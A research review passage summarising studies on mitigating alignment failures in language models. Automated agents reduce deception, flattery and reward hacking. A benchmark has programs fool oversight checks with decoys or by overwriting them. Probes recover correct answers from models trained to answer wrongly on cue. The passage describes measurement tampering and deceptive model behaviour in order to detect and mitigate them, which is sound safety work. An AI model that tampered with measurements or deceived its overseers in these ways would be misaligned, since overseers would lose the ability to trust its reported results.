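*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) made several parts of the comparison stricter. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Every method got the same compute, one GPU for about 30 minutes. The rules barred using benchmark data or learning from a stronger model's outputs, and another model checked the code before each run.

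A method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closes. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so they could not ignore any benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

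Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results for each problem. The best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to perfect behaviour. These percentages are not PGRs, because even a model trained on correct labels may not behave perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also separated choosing a method from testing it. They selected whichever leading method did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, then tested it with the auditing tool Petri in conversations of one to five turns. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize.

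The comparison with people was again unequal. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, and the second averages all the human proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

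Hybrid methods were common here too. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Some agents used activation steering to produce cleaner training examples, which made an interpretability tool part of an elicitation method. For harmful requests, methods combined safety training with edits to the activation direction linked to refusals.

But the agents mostly followed the dominant literature on each problem, so a family of methods may be missing from the best performers because few agents tried it. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods on two problems, the benchmark scores were as good or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

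A smaller experiment used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to the real problem than an experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 could see each attempt's audit score. An engineer whose model has written a million lines of code has no comparable score to improve, and neither does someone facing a failure that the audits don't cover.

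### When the measurements can be wrong

An older testbed compares fine-tuning and probes more directly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where every available measurement indicates success although the task has failed. In one of its four datasets, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault. Three checks measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three by leaving decoys or overwriting the checks.

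Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and a harder untrusted part, where they sometimes aren't. A method may use the measurements from both parts but never the correct labels for the untrusted one. Its score is AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a real success above a fake one. The setup resembles easy-to-hard generalization, except that the measurements also provide labels for the hard examples, some of them misleading.

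The simple baselines fine-tune a model to predict the measurements, using either the trusted data alone or all the data. Three other methods train a probe on a model that already predicts the measurements. One trains the probe to detect tampering, using examples where the measurements contradict each other. Another trains it to detect what distinguishes untrusted successes from trusted ones. The third removes information about the measurements from the activations before training the probe. Exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole model but leaves out some untrusted examples when training it to predict the overall verdict.

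| Dataset | What happened |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit | The tampering probe did best, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly |
| Texts rewritten according to hidden conditions | The tampering probe did best |
| Programs that may pass their tests without being correct | The simple baselines did best |

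The baselines did best on the dataset closest to a problem programmers already have. Roger and colleagues had trouble training models to predict the measurements there, and failed tampering left no strong evidence, so the tampering probe had less to learn from. On the diamond dataset, the probe that first removes information about the measurements overtook the other two when fake successes were common relative to real ones. So a developer who doesn't know how often tampering happens can't be sure which probe to use.

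Roger and colleagues tuned their methods without the correct labels for untrusted data, but used those labels to choose which methods to feature in the main paper. The featured methods may therefore look slightly better as a group than they would on new data.

### Probes on models that answer differently for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For example, an addition model would accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets. In the most important test, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. A good probe should report the correct answer even though the model gives a wrong one.

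The best probe was ordinary logistic regression on contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer. Its PGR was 0.75, compared with 0.54 for CCS. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including the hard ones, its PGR fell to 0.15. This weakens the case for unsupervised methods, whose main attraction is that they can learn from questions nobody can label. But if CCS worked well on the easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, whereas some supervised probes followed the model's false answers, especially in later layers.

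The ranking depended on the wording of the prompts. The table gives PGR for Mistral 7B. PCA (principal component analysis) is unsupervised, like CCS.

| Probe | One wording | Many wordings | Many wordings, always ending with the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CCS, trained on easy questions | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
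| PCA, trained on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

With one prompt wording, logistic regression led PCA by 0.52. When the prompts always ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, PCA led by 0.02, even though it used labels only to decide which end of its scale meant "true". Those labels were the correct answers to Bob's hard questions, which a real user wouldn't have.

The training method also mattered. Most of the models were trained with LoRA, which changes only a small number of parameters. On these models, the probe based on average activations had a PGR of 0.68 and CCS had 0.53. On fully fine-tuned models, they had 0.57 and 0.58 respectively. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the choice of probe may need to depend on how the model was trained, which an outside auditor may not know.

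They also tested a detector that only flags answers as suspicious. It learned what the probes' outputs look like on Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual each new case was. Its AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's was around 0.94 with most of the supervised probes. A developer could use such a detector to decide when to distrust the model and a probe to suggest the correct answer. However, the detector would get no credit under PGR because it doesn't answer the question.
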